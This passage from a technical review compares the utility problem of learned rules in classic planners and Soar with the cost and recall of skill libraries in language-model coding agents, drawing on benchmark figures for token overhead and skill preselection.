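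Etzioni and Etzioni responded with statistical tests that treat unsolved problems in the way least favourable to the system that seems faster. Most of the differences they tested in Etzioni's data remained significant. Agent experiments have the same problem, because an experimenter who stops each run after a fixed number of steps or tokens can't see how much longer the agent without skills would have needed.

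### Where PRODIGY's estimates went wrong

Gratch and DeJong found that PRODIGY could adopt rules that made it up to ten times slower, despite its utility check. They blamed the way it estimated savings. PRODIGY relied on a single example, which may be a poor guide to what a rule saves on other problems, and it treated rules as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose two rules both keep the planner out of the same dead end, which would take 10 seconds to explore. PRODIGY may credit each rule with saving 10 seconds, although the second saves nothing and adds the time needed to match it. Zito-Wolf pointed out that interactions can also cause the opposite error, when poor rules reduce the savings credited to good ones and PRODIGY discards the wrong rule.

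Their own system, COMPOSER, tests a candidate rule's conditions during problem solving without letting the rule influence the search. Afterwards it works out which parts of the search the rule would have avoided, and subtracts the time spent testing the conditions from the time those parts took. It adopts the rule only after seeing enough problems to establish a benefit at a chosen level of confidence. It then discards its figures for the remaining candidates, because the new rule may have changed their value.

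Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with PRODIGY's method and several others in three domains, and COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in each. In BIN-WORLD, an artificial domain, it did so by adopting no rules. Other methods learned rules there that slowed the planner, so an empty library was the best available.

But reliable estimates take a lot of data. A competing method with stricter statistical guarantees accepted no rules within the 100 training problems that the other systems received. An agent in SkillFlow sees only eight or nine tasks in a family, so it can use a skill it writes halfway through on at most four or five more. The agent can judge whether the skill looks sensible, but it can't measure the skill's utility very precisely.

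### When explanation-based learning pays

Measuring utility is laborious, so it would help to know in advance which rules are likely to be worth having. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, argued that PRODIGY's success depended on finding *nonrecursive* explanations, which are those that don't prove a fact using another fact of the same kind.

The blocks world has simple examples of both. A block is *above* another if it rests directly on it or on a block that is above it. A program has to apply this definition nine times to prove that the top block of a ten-block tower is above the bottom one. A rule built from the proof describes a tower of exactly ten blocks, so a tower of eleven needs another rule with even more conditions. Such rules have lower utility because they rarely apply and take longer to test. By contrast, the proof that the hand cannot pick up B because A is on top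 of it has the same few steps however tall the tower is, so the resulting rule is short and applies often.

This may also explain why, in Minton's results, most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failures or from goals that interfered with each other, rather than from successes. Zito-Wolf notes that explanations of success tend to be recursive because they must cover every step up to the goal, whereas a failure often has a single local cause.

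Etzioni tested the theory with STATIC, a program that derives control rules by analysing the definition of a domain instead of the trace of a solved problem. It matched PRODIGY's learned rules in all of Minton's domains. In the 1994 figures it was faster, with totals of 47, 226 and 685 seconds compared with PRODIGY's 139, 292 and 1,262. So in these domains, solving problems gave PRODIGY little that it could not have obtained from the domain's definition alone.

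Gratch and DeJong doubted that nonrecursive explanations were the reason. STATIC and PRODIGY can generate quite different rules, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. They therefore built a version of PRODIGY that kept exactly the rules with nonrecursive explanations. The results cast doubt on this criterion, and STATIC had also learned harmful rules in BIN-WORLD. Etzioni's theory explains well why some rules are long and rarely useful, but a nonrecursive rule can still take more time to check than it saves if the situation it describes seldom arises.

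### How one rule can slow down a whole system

In Soar, a single chunk could cancel the benefit of learning. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured eight tasks before and after chunking. They separately measured the number of actions Soar carried out and the time it needed for each action, most of which it spends matching rules. An overall speedup below 1 means Soar became slower.

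| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speedup | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6× | 25× | 0.25 | 5 |
| Two queens | 5.2× | 17× | 0.32 | 3 |
| Grid | 13.5× | 17× | 0.85 | 14 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5× | 6.7× | 0.99 | 11 |
| Farmer | 11.1× | 2.2× | 5.04 | 14 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2× | 1.2× | 5.16 | 4 |
| Water jug | 9.1× | 1.8× | 5.22 | 11 |
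| Syllogisms | 11.6× | 1.1× | 10.27 | 10 |

Chunking reduced the number of actions in every task. But in the magic square, where the solver places the numbers 1 to 9 so that all lines have the same sum, each action took 25 times as long, and Soar was four times slower overall. It had learned only five chunks, so the slowdown came from individual chunks being very slow to match, not from the number of rules in memory.

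The grid task shows how this happens. Soar has to find a path between two points on a grid where each interior point links to four neighbours. Suppose it learns a rule that applies if there is a path of five links from the current position. The rule has one condition per link: the current point links to a second point, the second links to a third, and so on.

The matcher, the part of Soar that tests rules, can satisfy the first condition in 4 ways. Each of those leaves 4 ways to satisfy the second, which makes 16 partial matches. The next three conditions produce 64, 256 and 4⁵ = 1,024, for a total of 1,364 across all five stages. If every point had only one outgoing link, each stage would have 1 partial match, for a total of 5. In general, with *B* choices per condition and *D* conditions, the work is B + B² + … + Bᴰ, so it grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

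A planner searching the same grid could head towards the target and ignore most of these paths. Soar's matcher uses no knowledge about which paths look promising, and it always finds every possible match. Nothing Soar learns can interrupt the matcher, because matching happens below the level at which Soar makes decisions.

Rule length was a poor guide to how much work a chunk took to match. Chunks that took a lot of work averaged 23.2 conditions, and those that took little averaged 18.2. It mattered more whether the conditions involved attributes with several values, such as a point with four links or a state containing three blocks. When an attribute has only one value, the matcher has no alternatives to try. Length did matter in the eight-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a frame. Soar's chunks there averaged 34 conditions because each compared the positions of tiles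 with their positions in the goal. When Tambe and colleagues marked each tile in advance as in place or out of place, the average fell to 22 conditions, and the increase in time per action fell from 6.7-fold to 4-fold.

The order of the conditions also mattered because testing the most restrictive ones first eliminates many partial matches early. The best order made the slow tasks two to three times faster per action. But finding that order could take up to an hour for one rule, and even the best order did not remove the exponential growth in the worst case.

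Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only four of several dozen tasks in Soar's history, the four at the top of the table. All four are small puzzles, and a programmer could have rewritten the rules by hand. But Soar builds its chunks automatically, so it could acquire a very expensive one without anyone noticing until the program slowed down.

### Why a rule can cost more than the search it replaces

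A learned rule summarizes a search, yet it can take longer to use than the search took. In *Learning Efficient Rules by Maintaining the Explanation Structure*, Kim and Rosenbloom traced the extra time to information that Soar loses when it compiles a solution into a rule.

One such loss is of search control. While solving the problem, Soar may have used rules for preferring some moves over others, so it followed a narrow path. If the learned rule omits those preferences, the matcher also searches the paths that Soar ignored. Kim and Rosenbloom described this effect in 1993. Their later paper shows that a rule can become slow to match even when it includes the preferences, because Soar turns a structured explanation into a flat list of conditions.

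In the original solution, several small rules fire separately and pass on their results. Suppose two of these rules each find 10 partial matches, 20 in total, and each rule narrows its matches down to a single result. If the conditions of both rules are instead put in one flat list, the matcher may start on the second group of conditions before it has finished narrowing down the first. It then combines each of the 10 partial matches from one group with each of the 10 from the other, which makes 100.

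Flattening causes three further losses:

- If the original solution used the same rule twice, Soar could share the work. The flat rule repeats those conditions, and in one of Kim and Rosenbloom's examples this raised the number of partial matches from 15 to 19.
- Soar uses a quick method to put the conditions in order, and the result may be a bad order. In another example, the original solution needed 15 partial matches, the best flat order 10, and a poor one 16.
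- A flat list has no efficient way to apply the preferences that guided the original search, even when the learner has kept them.

The examples are small, but these losses multiply in larger tasks. Kim and Rosenbloom divided the magic square into nine subproblems, one for each number. Without learning, Soar averaged 4.51 seconds per subproblem. With ordinary learning, it could not get past the first, because the new rule generated over eight million partial matches and Soar ran out of memory. When they changed the matcher so that the learned rule could keep the structure of the original solution, Soar averaged 0.50 seconds.

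Jihie Kim's doctoral thesis, *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* (1996), extended the analysis. It breaks chunking into steps, each of which turns one runnable form of the solution into another, and measures how much computation the solution takes after each step. A step that increases the computation has discarded something useful. With modified steps, Soar was consistently faster after learning than before in the domains Kim tried.

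### The same calculation in tokens

For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent of match time is the number of *tokens* (words and fragments of words) the model reads. Providers usually charge by the token. A coding agent's prompt includes the name and description of every installed skill, so each skill uses tokens even in runs where the agent never opens it.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured this ongoing overhead in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They gave agents 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies the relevant skills for each task, and added irrelevant skills from a pool of more than 20,000 downloaded from an online skill market. Three models with downloadable weights, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted every task three times in each condition.

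An agent read an average of 485,000 tokens per run with no irrelevant skills in its library, 619,000 with 100, and 1,952,000 with 1,000. That is an average increase of about 1,340 tokens per irrelevant skill with 100 and 1,467 with 1,000, so the extra reading seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of irrelevant skills. The agents' output stayed at about 13,000 tokens throughout.

The descriptions are much shorter than 1,467 tokens. When Liu and colleagues had a model read the list once to choose suitable skills, 1,000 irrelevant skills took about 36,000 tokens, or 36 each. But an agent calls its model many times during a task, and each call includes the whole prompt again. If the agent's list is about as compact, the figures imply around 40 calls per run.

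These numbers fit into Minton's formula. The fixed overhead of 1,467 tokens per run replaces the match cost, and the application frequency becomes the share of runs in which the agent uses the skill. Suppose a skill saves 50,000 tokens per use, perhaps because the agent no longer has to work out the structure of a file format. It breaks even if the agent uses it in 1,467 / 50,000, or about 3%, of runs. A skill that saves 5,000 tokens per use must be used in about 29% of runs to break even, and one that saves only 1,000 can never break even.

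Few skills in a large general-purpose library are likely to be used in at least 3% of runs. Even if every run used two skills, the average skill in a library of 1,000 would be used in only 0.2% of runs. To break even at that rate, it would have to save over 700,000 tokens per use, more than an agent in this experiment read in an entire run without irrelevant skills. A library of that size therefore can't save tokens on average if every description stays in the prompt, though a small collection for one kind of work easily could.

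The savings must also be net of the tokens added by using the skill. After an agent opens a skill, its text normally stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again at every later call. Instructions of 2,000 tokens, opened with 30 calls still to go, add 60,000 tokens to the run, which is more than the 50,000 saved in the example.

Minton's formula also leaves out the work of producing the item. In Soar this was small, because chunking uses a record of what the program has already done. An agent has to call a model to write each skill, and a skill that it never uses again saves no work to offset the work of writing it.

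### When skills buy success instead of tokens

Most people don't install skills mainly to save tokens. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5 solved 26.8% of the tasks at least once in three attempts without skills, and 57.3% with the relevant ones. To count this benefit, the savings term has to include the value of the extra successes, which depends on the user.

If input costs one dollar per million tokens, the standing cost of a skill is about 0.15 cents per run. If an agent uses the skill in 1% of runs, and the skill raises the chance of success in those runs by 10 percentage points, it produces one additional success per 1,000 runs, at a standing cost of $1.47. A company that uses the agent to prepare tax returns would be happy to pay that, but someone who uses it to rename holiday photos might not.

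Classical planners rarely needed this second calculation, because their users could measure both sides in the same unit, seconds. The calculation makes agents' libraries much easier to justify but harder to audit. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) points out that a high rate of use does not necessarily mean high utility.

A larger library can also reduce the benefit of the skills in it. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment opened relevant skills less often when many others were installed. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, MiniMax M2.5 solved 29.3% of the tasks, barely more than the 26.8% it solved with no skills. An estimate that treats each skill separately misses this effect, just as PRODIGY's estimates missed interactions between rules.

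### Prompt caching and preselection

Two techniques can lower the standing cost. One is *prompt caching*. If a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation for that text and charge less for those tokens. A list of skills suits caching well because it sits near the start of the prompt and normally doesn't change during a task.

Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. A description of 36 tokens, read once at full price and 39 times at the lower one, then costs as much as about 180 ordinary tokens instead of about 1,440. If the 50,000 tokens that the skill saves would all have been charged at full price, the break-even point drops from about 3% of runs to less than 0.4%. But much of an agent's input is earlier conversation that the model rereads at each call, and this can be cached too. If all the saved tokens were cached, they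 would be worth only 5,000 ordinary tokens, and the break-even point would return to between 3 and 4%. Caching makes a large library cheaper to run, but whether it makes the average skill more worthwhile depends on how many of the tokens the skill saves would have been cached.

The other technique is *preselection*, in which a separate step picks a few skills before the agent starts work and hides the rest. Liu and colleagues tried three versions, each limited to five skills. In one, a model reads the whole list and chooses. In another, a program compares embeddings of the task and the skills, much as Voyager does. The hybrid version has a model write several search queries, retrieves candidates for each, and then has a model choose among them. The average totals per run, in thousands of tokens, include the cost of the selection:

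| Irrelevant skills | All descriptions in prompt | Model chooses | Embedding search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 | 494 | 507 | 513 |
| 10 | 494 | 509 | 494 | 519 |
| 100 | 632 | 508 | 506 | 497 |
| 1,000 | 1,966 | 547 | 503 | 554 |
| 10,000 | not run | not run | 469 | 547 |

Differences of 10,000 or 20,000 tokens in this table probably mean little, since the totals vary by about that much even with no irrelevant skills to filter out. With 10 irrelevant skills, preselection saves nothing. With 100 it saves about a fifth of the tokens, and with 1,000 almost three-quarters.

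Preselection works so well because a description no longer has to pass through the model 40 times. If the model reads the list once, each skill adds about 36 tokens per run, so a skill that saves 50,000 tokens per use breaks even if the agent uses it once in about 1,400 runs. With embedding search, the model never reads the descriptions of skills that the search rejects, so library size has almost no effect on the token count. Voyager had this advantage from the start because it used vector search.

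Preselection takes time, and it can leave out a skill that the agent turns out to need. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the median delay was 19 seconds when a model read the full list and 41 seconds for the hybrid version. These delays are short compared with the runs, which averaged 15.3 minutes without irrelevant skills. Reading all 1,000 descriptions at every step quadrupled the input but lengthened the average run by only 11%, to 17.0 minutes. An experimenter who used Minton's original measure, time, would therefore have seen a mild slowdown and missed the much larger increase in input tokens.

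### Could a single skill be an expensive chunk?

An expensive chunk slows the program while it tests whether the chunk applies. A skill's description can't cause the same problem, because the model reads it from beginning to end, and the number of tokens is proportional to its length regardless of how many files, cells or web pages it might refer to. A description of 200 tokens takes more processing than one of 36, but anyone can see this from the file, whereas Soar's users couldn't tell from a chunk's length how long it would take to match.

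A skill can still add a lot of computation after the agent has opened it. The simplest case is a long set of instructions, which the model rereads at each call. The instructions may also create unnecessary work, much like the loss of search control in Soar. Suppose an agent finds an error in a workbook by going straight to the one sheet that had changed, and then writes a skill with instructions to check every sheet. The skill leaves out the clue that kept the original search short. On a workbook with 80 sheets, following the skill could take much longer than solving the problem from scratch.

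A script can resemble the grid example even more closely. Suppose a skill for planning staff rotas includes a program that tries every possible assignment. With 4 people and 5 shifts, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 assignments, and the program finishes at once. With 10 people and 20 shifts, there are 10²⁰, and the program would not finish in any practical amount of time. The skill's author may have tested only the small case, and the skill's description would not reveal the problem.

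Even then, the agent runs the script only after deciding to use the skill, whereas Soar's matcher tests an expensive chunk even in situations where the chunk does not apply. In Minton's formula, a slow script reduces the savings, possibly to well below zero, but does not add to the match cost. An agent can also stop a program that has run for too long and try something else, which Soar could not do with its matcher. If someone has set a time limit, the harm from a slow script is therefore mostly confined to the tasks the agent chooses it for.

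## Does a larger library make the right skill harder to find?

A single chunk that took a lot of work to match could slow Soar down, and in theory so could a very large number of chunks that each took little. Tambe and colleagues called the second problem the *average growth effect*, in which the average work of matching rises as a program learns more rules. Agents have a similar problem because each extra skill description adds tokens to their prompts. But they can also fail to open a skill that fits the task, which could not happen in Soar.

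### Soar with 100,000 rules

In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell looked for the average growth effect in Dispatcher-Soar, the program that routed messages through an office network. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 random problems. They measured matching work by counting the partial matches in each *decision cycle*, Soar's basic step of making and carrying out one decision. The count stayed level, and even fell slightly. They had expected it to rise, because the data structure that held the rules had grown eightfold.

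Each decision cycle nevertheless took longer as chunks were added. The average time started at 1.28 seconds and rose by 0.47 seconds, or 37% of the starting time, per 10,000 chunks, for reasons the researchers could not identify. But on ten test problems, Dispatcher-Soar needed a seventh as many decision cycles with the chunks as without them. If cycles on those problems also slowed by 37%, the program solved them about five times faster.

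Only 10.3% of the chunks fired on a later problem. The rest were in effect distractors, but they didn't stop the useful chunks from firing.

The slowdown came from Rete, the algorithm that Soar uses for matching. Rete stores partial matches and updates them when a fact changes, so it doesn't have to retest every rule at each step. For each condition of a rule, Rete has a junction that combines two lists, one of facts that satisfy the condition and one of partial matches for the conditions before it. If either list is empty, the junction can't produce anything, but checking it still takes a little time. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) showed that a change in the facts affected more rules as the total number of rules grew.

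Doorenbos (1994) found in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* that almost all the slowdown in Dispatcher-Soar came from Rete checking junctions that had no partial matches. Such a check creates no new partial match, which would explain why the 1992 count missed the problem. The remedy, called *unlinking*, disconnects a junction from its list of facts while its list of partial matches is empty. This removed virtually all the slowdown that came with learning 100,000 rules.

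Disconnecting junctions in only one direction did not solve the problem in Assembler, a model of a person inserting parts into circuit boards. Assembler's rules shared their first few conditions, but each then tested for a different slot on the board. Whenever the shared conditions held, Rete checked a junction for every slot the program had learned about, although only a few slots mattered at the time. Doorenbos therefore also disconnected each junction from its partial matches while it had no facts. With both kinds of unlinking, five of seven test systems learned over 100,000 rules without a significant increase in the work of matching. Doorenbos (1995) reports in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* that the improved matcher reduced or eliminated the utility problem in every system he tested.

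The two kinds of unlinking can interfere with each other. If both of a junction's lists are empty and Rete disconnects it from both, no later change will reach it, and the rule will silently stop working. Doorenbos avoided this by keeping the junction connected to whichever list became empty first. He proved that, apart from a possible one-off check when a junction is new, no other way of combining the two methods leaves fewer useless checks. Because unlinking skips only checks that can't produce a match, it doesn't change which matches Soar finds. A large rule base could make Soar slow, but Soar still found every rule whose conditions held.

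### Picking a skill from a list

A language model has no such guarantee, because it judges descriptions instead of testing conditions. The simplest way to measure that judgment is to give the model a list of skills and a request, and ask only which skill fits. Li (2026) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. Li wrote 200 artificial skills, five in each of 40 categories, and sampled from them to make libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Each request was meant to fit exactly one skill.

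Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted a curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

Here *n* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has fallen to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is about 92 and γ about 1.7. With α at 0.97, the fitted accuracy is 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. The curve looks more like a steady decline, already well under way at 50 skills, than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy holds steady up to a threshold and then drops sharply.

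The 20% at the end may be a clue to what went wrong, because a model that always found the right category but then guessed among the five skills in it would also be right 20% of the time.

Li tested the effect of similar skills by adding competitors. For example, a skill for adding numbers might compete with one for averaging them, which has a similar description but produces a different result. Without competitors, both models chose correctly every time, even from 20 skills. With one competitor per skill, accuracy fell to between 70 and 93%, depending on the model and the number of skills. With two, it fell to between 37 and 83%. Replacing 20 distinct skills with ten pairs of similar ones lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points, although the number of skills stayed the same. Text length mattered much less. When Li included each skill's instructions in the list, accuracy was about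 the same with 30 tokens of instructions per skill as with 300.

Models newer than GPT-4o also make mistakes when choosing among similar skills. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) mixed the relevant skills for real SkillsBench tasks with others that were similar, dissimilar or randomly chosen. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 select useful skills without doing the task, and separately ranked the skills by embedding. The table shows how often the top-ranked skill was relevant and what share of the models' selections were relevant.

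| Other skills in the pool | Embedding search, 5 skills | Embedding search, 100 skills | Models, 5 skills | Models, 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | 96.6% | 93.2% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Random | 97.7% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 69.8% |
| Similar | 70.5% | 53.4% | 53.1% | 43.7% |

Both methods did worse with five similar skills than with 100 dissimilar ones. For an agent that only has to choose a skill, a larger library seems to make the choice harder mainly because it is more likely to contain similar skills.

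### Opening a skill in the middle of a task

Coding agents usually have to notice that a skill would help while they are reading files, planning commands and fixing errors. Liu and colleagues measured how much harder this is than choosing skills as a separate task, in the same runs that showed the growth in tokens. They kept all the relevant skills in the library and varied only the number of irrelevant ones. In the table, *recall* is the share of the relevant skills that the agent opened or, in the selection test, chose.

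| Irrelevant skills | Recall during the task | Runs in which the agent opened no skill | Recall when only selecting | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 91.5% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 88.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 38.6% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the agents opened barely a quarter of the relevant ones, and in more than half the runs they opened no skills. When the same models saw the same list and only had to select skills, they selected almost three-quarters of the relevant ones. The gap was largest for GLM-5, which opened 20.9% of the relevant skills during the tasks but selected 82.5% when it only had to select them.

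Irrelevant skills rarely drew the agents away from the right ones. With the largest library, the agents opened an irrelevant skill in only about 7% of runs, and some of those skills were close substitutes, such as "pdf-reader" for "pdf". Depending on the model, 76 to 89% of the skills they opened were relevant.

As the library grew, recall fell proportionally more on tasks that called for several skills. It fell from 91.9% to 38.0% on tasks with one relevant skill and from 58.8% to 14.8% on tasks with four or more. Recall also fell for stronger models in a smaller test on 37 tasks, from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4.

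### What the irrelevant descriptions do

A list of 1,000 skills makes the prompt much longer, and models can lose track of information in long prompts. To test whether length lowered recall, Liu and colleagues took ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills and replaced each irrelevant skill's name, description and file location with placeholders of about the same length. This kept the prompt long but removed most of its meaning. Recall rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, not far below the 73.5% that agents reached with no irrelevant skills.

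Hiding only the descriptions worked almost as well, with a recall of 63.3%. Hiding only the names gave 43.7%, hiding only the locations gave 47.5%, and hiding both gave 51.7%. Each of these partial tests used a single run per task and model, so small differences between them mean little. But the descriptions, rather than length alone, clearly caused most of the loss in recall.

The placeholders remove distractions, but they also make the handful of readable entries stand out clearly among 1,000 blanks, which could never happen in a real library. The result is therefore stronger evidence that length is not the main cause than it is of how the descriptions interfere.

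Part of the trouble seems to come from having to select skills while also doing the task. Liu and colleagues told the agents to consider which skills they needed before starting work, which raised recall on the ten tasks from 18.6% to 44.6%. But the agents named only 39.9% of the relevant skills in their plans, compared with 70.6% when the same models only had to select skills. Agents also failed to carry out their plans. In a task about adaptive cruise control, GLM-5 said it would load three skills, for control loops, vehicle motion and performance metrics. It loaded only the first, and the run failed.

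Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent working on a task treats each skill description as a standing instruction to open that skill if a certain situation arises. With 1,000 skills, it has to keep track of 1,000 such instructions while doing the task. When the agent only has to select a skill, it just compares each description with the request. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess about what happens inside the models, which the experiments did not examine.

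### Does the trouble start at ten skills?

In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a drop in much smaller libraries. Their benchmark pairs 79 real skills with 177 tasks. In one experiment, they put each task's skill in a library of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, with the others chosen at random, and recorded whether the agent opened the right skill, a wrong one or none.

Most models reliably opened the right skill when it was the only one in the library. The rate fell mostly between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, and changed little from there up to 30. Han and colleagues conclude that adding skills causes an initial drop rather than a steady decline. When agents failed, they mostly opened no skill at all, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. They chose a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs, usually one with a broad description, such as "software-architecture".

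The two experiments found declines of different shapes, but they cover different ranges. Liu and colleagues found only a modest drop with ten irrelevant skills and a much larger one between 100 and 1,000, a range that Han and colleagues did not test. The levelling off between 10 and 30 skills therefore doesn't show that a library can grow to hundreds of skills without further loss. The starting points also differ. An agent with one skill in its library has nothing to choose between, whereas the SkillsBench tasks came with 2.5 relevant skills on average before the researchers added any others.

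How often an agent opens a skill also depends on its *harness*, the software that runs the model and supplies its prompts and tools. Han and colleagues ran the same models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 opened it more often in Claude Code, in 97% of runs compared with 84% in Codex. An agent can therefore miss a skill partly because of how the harness presents the library, and there may be no fixed number of skills that a model can handle.

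In another test, Han and colleagues put the skill's full text in the prompt from the start, and the models used it more often, particularly those that had tended to miss it. But in runs where a model used the skill both with and without the full text in the prompt, it followed the instructions about equally well. The main obstacle was recognizing from a short description that the skill was worth opening.

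### When agents open too much

Jiang and colleagues also had the agents carry out the SkillsBench tasks with the whole pool available, and got very different figures. They measured *precision*, the share of the skills an agent used that were relevant to the task. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, precision fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%.

On SkillsBench, the agents' precision of 3.3% was little better than the 2.5% they would have had by opening all 100 skills, given about 2.5 relevant skills per task. These agents seem to have searched the library haphazardly, whereas those tested by Liu and colleagues mostly ignored it.

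Both experiments included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the models can't account for the difference. With 100 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues measured a precision of 100% for Gemini and 90.5% for GPT-5.4. The difference is more likely to come from the harnesses or from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues counted a skill if the agent loaded it by name or read its SKILL.md file. Jiang and colleagues used the record of each run to identify which skills the agent had accessed. If an agent searches a whole folder of skills with one command, a broad definition of access could include every file in it.

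The two experiments agree much more closely on recall. In pools of 100, agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiment still accessed 54 to 74% of the relevant skills, depending on the condition. With 100 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues found recall of 58% for Gemini and 52% for GPT-5.4. When precision falls, the agent reads more useless text but has not necessarily missed the useful text.

### Why success falls less than loading

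The success rate in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues stayed flat partly because the agents still found most of the relevant skills. Jiang and colleagues add that a related skill can sometimes do the job of the intended one, and that opening the right skill doesn't guarantee success. The success rate would also stay flat if the skills made little difference to these tasks.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the loss of recall was much larger, and success did fall, from 51.6% to 38.6%. That is a drop of a quarter, while recall fell by almost two-thirds. But some of the tasks never required a skill. With no skills at all, the three models solved an average of 29.2% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. It makes more sense to compare recall with the part of the success rate that the skills added:

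| Irrelevant skills | Success rate | Added by skills (points) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6% | 22.4 | 73.6% |
| 100 | 49.4% | 20.2 | 53.3% |
| 1,000 | 38.6% | 9.4 | 27.4% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the benefit of having skills fell by 58%, almost as much as recall, which fell by 63%. This decline is less visible in the overall success rate because more than half of that rate didn't depend on skills.

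With 100 irrelevant skills in the library, the agents lost over a quarter of their recall but only a tenth of the benefit. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded, so an agent could miss the skill twice and still get full credit. The agents may also have dropped the less important skills first.

A strong model can make a failing library even harder to notice. On the 37 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted, its recall fell by 50 points, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, a difference of one task. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the library was working well. Li's test of pure selection has the opposite bias because it counts every wrong choice as a failure, even when an agent could have recovered.

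### How much preselection recovers

If agents select skills well but fail to open them, preselection is an obvious remedy. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the three versions that kept token use down also recovered much of the lost performance. Each cell of the table gives recall during the task, then the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Irrelevant skills | No preselection | Model chooses | Embedding search | Hybrid |
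|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.2% / 54.3% | 73.6% / 52.4% | 70.1% / 48.0% | 72.9% / 53.7% |
| 100 | 53.3% / 49.4% | 73.0% / 54.9% | 69.3% / 49.6% | 70.5% / 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% / 38.6% | 62.0% / 51.6% | 58.6% / 46.5% | 67.1% / 52.8% |
| 10,000 | not run | not run | 48.5% / 41.5% | 55.2% / 50.4% |

With ten irrelevant skills, preselection raised recall a little but did not improve success. With 1,000, both the hybrid method and a model that read the whole list restored success to about the level reached with no irrelevant skills. The hybrid method still worked well with 10,000, while plain embedding search lost about half the benefit of having skills.

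Embedding search has trouble with multi-step tasks because a single query may focus on one step. A request to extract figures from a PDF, adjust them for inflation and plot the result might return five skills for PDFs and none for plotting. The hybrid method uses several queries, which can cover different parts of the task. With 10,000 irrelevant skills in the library, its first round of retrieval found every relevant skill for 86.2% of tasks, compared with 78.0% for a single query that returned the same number of candidates.

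The drawback of preselection is that the agent never sees a skill that the selection leaves out. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the hybrid method passed on an average of 1.97 of the 2.52 relevant skills per task, embedding search 1.85, and the model that read the list 1.78. Agents still solved more tasks with the model's selections than with those from embedding search, so which skills are passed on matters as well as how many. The limit of five skills also meant that the three tasks with six or seven relevant skills could not receive them all. Preselection also delays the start of the task. Liu and colleagues propose repeating the selection during the task, which might recover a skill whose relevance becomes apparent only partway through.

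Preselection can work on far larger collections if the selecting model is good enough. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested a selection system on 75 requests with libraries of 1,000 to 79,141 skills. The cost per selection changed little, but results with the small model GPT-5.4 mini got worse once the library reached 50,000 skills.

A separate selector may also be worse than the agent at interpreting the task, and it doesn't improve when someone upgrades the agent's model. *The Router Within* (2026) raises this objection and proposes GAVEL, a system that uses the agent's own model to select skills in two steps. GAVEL first uses the model's internal state to quickly compare the task with every skill in the library. The model then reads the full text of only the top candidates, because reading every skill would take far too long.

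### Sorting skills into groups

In *hierarchical routing*, the model first picks a group of skills and then a skill within it, so it chooses from a series of short lists instead of one long one. Li tested this with libraries of up to 120 skills in groups of three near-synonyms. With 60 or more skills, it raised accuracy from about 45% to 83–85% for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o.

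These gains are probably larger than a real library would see. Li built the library from clearly distinct groups, but a real skill can fit more than one. A skill for extracting tables from PDF invoices could belong under PDFs, spreadsheets or accounting, and a model that opens the wrong group can't find it there. Some of the errors that the hierarchy prevented may also have been harmless, since skills in the same group had names like "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and a model that picked the wrong one might still have got the right answer. Choosing a group first also requires a second call to the model.

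The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists further methods, such as following recorded dependencies between skills or ranking candidates by their full text instead of descriptions. Researchers have tested these on different libraries and tasks, so it isn't yet clear which works best.

### Why Soar never missed a rule

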